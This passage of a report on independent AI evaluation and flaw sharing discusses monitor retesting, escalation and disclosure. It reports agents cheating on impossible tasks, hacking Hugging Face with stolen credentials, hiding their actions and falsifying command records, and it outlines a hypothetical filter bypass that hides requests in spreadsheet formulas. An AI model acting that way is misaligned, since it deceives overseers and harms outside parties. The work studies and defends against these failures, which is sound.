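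- If the attempts were spread over all kinds of session, an unrepaired monitor would catch all 20 about 15% of the time (0.91²⁰). The result is weak evidence that anything has changed.
- If all 20 were in sessions started by another agent, an unrepaired monitor would catch them all less than once in 5,000 tries (0.65²⁰). The developer has almost certainly improved the monitor there.

Neither result shows that the monitor now meets the original claim of missing no more than 2 in 100. Showing that would take about 150 attempts across all kinds of session without a miss. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so the evaluator should vary them and not reuse ones the developer has already seen. The retest should also count false alarms, because a team under pressure can fix a monitor's misses by making it flag nearly everything.

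### Escalation to the board or a government

The person responsible for acting on a finding may dispute it, miss the deadline or lack the authority to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, they also recommend escalating particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's governance has failed to deal with them.

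The contract should define what triggers each step of escalation. For example, an evaluator might go to the board if a serious flaw remains open after 30 days, or immediately if an agent could cause major harm within days. Without agreed triggers, an evaluator who bypasses a manager may look hostile and damage a relationship they need for the rest of the work. The contract also has to exempt these reports from its confidentiality clause, so that the evaluator can contact a regulator without the company's permission.

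Directors may want the release as much as the managers do, so a board isn't a fully independent judge. But it can stop a launch, which no evaluator can do, and a written warning makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know. Developers may share less with evaluators who can report them to a government, which is a reason to reserve that step for grave cases. Evaluators should still have the option, because if a company ignores both its evaluator and its board, only the government is left to turn to.

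### When an old result expires

Every finding depends on conditions that can change. The report should list them, so that readers know which changes would make the result obsolete:

- further training of the model, which can change its behaviour and how clearly it writes down its reasoning;
- a new version of the filter or monitor, or a different cut-off for raising a flag;
- new tools, permissions or kinds of session for internal agents;
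- a newly published jailbreak;
- a new threshold in the developer's policy;
- the discovery that a safeguard was not running.

The last two can invalidate a result even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone relying on an earlier finding that a model was below one of those thresholds would have to check that finding against the new threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. An outside review from those months that assumed the classifiers were working would need the same correction.

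Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth assessments for slow-moving matters such as a company's governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks for things that can change overnight, such as a system's configuration. An outsider usually can't see a configuration change, so the developer should have to tell the evaluator when one of the listed conditions no longer holds.

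A fixed testing schedule also becomes less adequate as progress speeds up. If models improve at 1.9 times the old rate, a capability result is as out of date after six months as it once was after eleven. An annual test that seemed frequent enough in 2024 would have to run about every six months.

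## Sharing lessons between developers and governments

When one developer fixes a flaw in its model, other companies' models may still have it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* quotes the researcher Ruth Appel, who calls AI flaws "transferable" because systems trained on similar data or built in similar ways often share them. But a description detailed enough to help another company's engineers fix the flaw may also help an attacker exploit it.

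### What to share, and with whom

| Lesson | Who benefits | What could leak | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and tools | Evaluators, and developers that can't build their own | Dangerous test questions | The public for the software, vetted testers for the questions |
| Test results | Customers, regulators and other developers | Which safeguards are weakest | The public for overall results, the developer and government for details |
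| Specific flaws | The affected developer and others with similar systems | A working attack | Those developers first, government if the flaw is severe, the public after the repair |
| Incident accounts | Victims, and anyone running similar agents | Victims' data, passwords and security details | Victims and government at once, other developers soon after, the public once the facts are firm |
| Evidence about repairs | Every developer with the same problem | How the defence works and what it misses | Other developers and governments, the public in outline |

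Results are hard to use without the methods behind them. If one developer's filter stops 95% of attacks and another's stops 80%, the second may have faced better attackers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes outside assessments difficult to compare. A common scale for rating flaws would help a little. Anthropic drafted its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks partly so that developers and governments could discuss the jailbreaks in consistent terms. In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

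Failed fixes may be the most neglected kind of lesson. A developer has little reason to publicize that it spent a month retraining a filter and that attackers got past it again in a day. But that information could save a month for any other developer about to try the same thing.

### One flaw, from discovery to public summary

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a chatbot's biology filter reads the words in a spreadsheet but not the words that its formulas produce. By hiding her requests in formulas, she gets usable answers to 40 of 50 dangerous questions. (The flaw, dates and numbers are invented.)

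On day 1 she privately sends the developer a report with the model version, the method and the number of attempts. She leaves out the dangerous answers, which the engineers don't need to receive, and keeps her own copy encrypted. The developer confirms the flaw the next day.

They agree on a 14-day deadline for the repair. Because that would leave the public exposed for two weeks, the developer also agrees to switch off spreadsheet uploads within 48 hours.

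On day 3 a coordinating body warns four other developers whose chatbots accept spreadsheets. Warning them before the first developer finishes its repair means more people know the trick, but waiting would leave the other chatbots exposed, and anyone who noticed the repair might guess the trick and try it elsewhere. The coordinator sends the four companies a harmless file whose formulas spell out a test phrase, so they can check their filters without receiving the dangerous questions. Two of the four find the same flaw. The coordinator also tells a government institute, which can check products from companies outside the arrangement.

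On day 14 the developer announces that the repair is ready, and the evaluator retests it with 60 new attempts. All 40 that use spreadsheets fail, but 9 of the 20 that hide text in the notes of a slide presentation succeed. The developer had repaired only its spreadsheet reader, not the broader weakness. The developer gets another week, and the coordinator tells the other two affected companies about the new variation. On day 21 the evaluator makes another 60 new attempts, and all of them fail. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts the success rate of such attacks below about 5%, if the attempts are independent. The evaluator also checks that ordinary spreadsheets and presentations still work.

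On day 45, after the other two companies have passed their retests, the evaluator publishes a summary. It names the affected products and gives the dates of notice and repair. It also explains that the filters missed text inside uploaded files and that the first repair was too narrow, but it omits the formulas.

If one company had not repaired its filter by day 45, the coordinator could have announced the open flaw in its product without describing the method. That would have put pressure on the company, but it would also have helped attackers work out where to look. If criminals had already been using the method in week one, the schedule would have been too slow, and every company should have switched off uploads at once.

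### What outside researchers can do today

Few of these steps are routine. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws the company had already fixed. Neither agreement clearly allowed a researcher to warn a second company about a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models.

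Researchers without such a route have to email the developer and may get no substantive response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much closer to the example. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for other dangerous subjects. They accept that researchers should keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but want agreements to let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, and publish a general account after the jailbreak is fixed.

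In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that groups that receive reports rarely share them with others who need them. They built a tool that lets a researcher write one report and send it to several developers and coordinators. One recipient is CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. Its experts plan to review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

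This is almost exactly the coordinator in the example. But at launch, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

### Exchanges between developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel. All its member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information members may share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company that learns of a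 rival model's new hacking ability may write a test for that ability, but may not use the information to make its own product more competitive.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could be used for good or harm. The Forum later credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share flaws. Publishing the number of flaws shared and the typical time to repair them would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

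The agreement's other weakness is that it covers only members, and Hugging Face was not one when OpenAI's models attacked it. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with other leading AI companies and to explore it with governments.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, in up to 70% of cases on some tests. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Anthropic's models did, but that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved well.

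The exercise let each company try its rival's tests on familiar behaviour and find gaps in its own tests. It was a weaker check than an independent evaluation, because both companies had a commercial interest in the comparison and each knew its own models better than its rival's. The models are long out of date, and the companies do not have to repeat the exercise.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body that would set safety standards without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Shared standards could make their test results comparable. But the companies would be writing standards that they have to meet themselves, so outsiders should have a say in them.

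### Government institutes and open software

UK AISI and the US institute CAISI mostly share what they find with the developer they are testing, as when CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. This gets flaws fixed quickly but doesn't warn rivals with similar agents. The institutes are well placed to warn them because they see several companies' systems, but they have to protect each company's secrets or the companies will stop cooperating. UK AISI's trends report therefore describes patterns across models without naming the systems, which helps policymakers but gives engineers few specific flaws to fix.

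Governments also compare methods. Ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests in several languages and, in 2025, tests of AI agents. Members mainly learned about testing itself, such as how much a small change in the set-up can alter a score. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. As the new name suggests, the network works to improve measurement, and it has no power to make developers fix anything.

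Lessons are easiest to share as open software. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free framework for writing and running evaluations. Teams that write their tests in Inspect can rerun each other's tests instead of rebuilding them from descriptions. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. But a mistake in a popular tool can distort many teams' results in the same way, so evaluators should repeat the most important evaluations with different software.

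### Learning from the Hugging Face incident

The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI is the most detailed public example of outsiders studying an AI developer's failure. On 29 July 2026 the parties agreed on seven questions. Wijk and colleagues would establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

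OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. It could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but could not establish whether OpenAI had made a repeat less likely.

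The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in depth with nine researchers.

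To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is a good way for other investigators to test records that a company has selected itself.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. This was awkward because Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. Its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that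 they would have. Having another developer's model reread a sample might have helped, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with a rival's model.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that a report can't be independent if the company can remove content, refuse future access and stop supplying free credits.

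The investigators had partly anticipated the commenter's objection. They wrote that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. The objection is a good reason to be cautious about the report's tone and omissions, but it is less persuasive against the central findings, which are detailed and very unflattering to OpenAI's models.

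Other developers can act on several of those findings:

- An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, and agents with impossible tasks went looking for ways to cheat. Developers can check that tasks are solvable, or reward an agent for reporting that one isn't.
- The agents communicated through a store of software packages that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Any company whose agents share such a store can look for messages in it.
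- Some agents learned to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. Companies can keep a second record that agents can't reach.

These problems aren't unique to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day and said that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims, so neither report provided an outside check of the repairs.

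METR proposes that AI companies systematically log cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Why companies and governments hold back

**Competition law** restricts what rivals can agree with one another. Sharing jailbreaks is unlikely to hurt customers, but companies doing so could end up discussing prices or launch dates too. The Forum reduces this risk by limiting what members share and how they may use it. Governments could also give companies a narrow legal exemption, as a 2015 US law did for sharing information about cyber threats. An agreement that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed a flaw is harder to defend, even if it would be safer. Companies should ask a competition authority before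 making one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit. Sharing makes this worse, because a report sent to five rivals is in six companies' files when a court demands documents. A law could address this by keeping the shared report, but not the original logs, out of court. Victims could still get the evidence they need, and a company couldn't hide an incident from a judge by sharing it with competitors.

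Outside researchers also have legal worries, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for standard protections for researchers. A developer can offer these protections on its own by promising not to sue or ban anyone who follows its published rules.

**National security** limits what governments can pass on. An institute that tests for weapons knowledge may be unable to explain why an answer is dangerous without revealing a secret. It can instead tell the developer which answers to block, or brief the developer's employees who hold security clearances. Secrecy can also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big developers had read an unpublished White House framework for reviewing advanced models,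 while open-source developers had largely been left out. The government could publish the procedure and keep only the sensitive test questions secret.

Fear of blame discourages people from reporting near misses, which cause no harm and are easy to keep quiet. Aviation has dealt with this through a voluntary, confidential reporting system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites that system as a precedent for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the draft plan, companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and the group would turn the reports into tests, detection rules and other guidance. Confidentiality shouldn't prevent victims from learning about an incident, and the draft provides for telling affected organisations promptly.

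### Central reporting or voluntary exchange

The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing, in which companies continually exchange what they know, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. It warns that a broad duty to report would make serious cases hard to spot among trivial ones. It also argues that voluntary sharing shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they gain from narrow duties, but both concerns are reasonable.

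Central reporting has two advantages over voluntary exchange. It is simpler to organise, since ten companies would need 45 agreements to share with one another in pairs but only ten to share with a central body. It also makes rare problems easier to recognise. If six companies each see one strange escape from a sandbox in a year, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but a central body that receives all six reports would probably investigate.

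A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for thieves. The body that holds it should store working attacks separately from the general descriptions and delete the attacks when it no longer needs them. It also needs enough staff to read the reports it receives because, as the Forum points out, requiring reports doesn't create the capacity to respond to them.

Deadlines are another problem, because a company that has to explain an incident within days may get the explanation wrong. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw its first account of why its models broke into real systems. A two-stage rule would help. Companies would first send a short, early notice of what happened and who may be affected, and later an analysis of the causes.

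SAFE would fall between the two systems. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations belong to the coalition behind it, and that participants would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records. According to Channel Dive, members would report incidents involving commercial and open-source AI systems. Governments could observe the exchange but not control it. Joining would be voluntary, so a company with a poor record could stay out.

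The two systems can work together if the law requires companies to report serious harm and a confidential exchange collects near misses. Sharing an incident with the exchange shouldn't excuse a company from reporting it to the government. The message board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May shows why near misses need their own channel. It had not yet caused the kind of harm that most reporting laws cover, and OpenAI's staff didn't recognise its importance. A confidential exchange could have warned them if the team had thought the board strange enough to mention and another company had already reported something similar.
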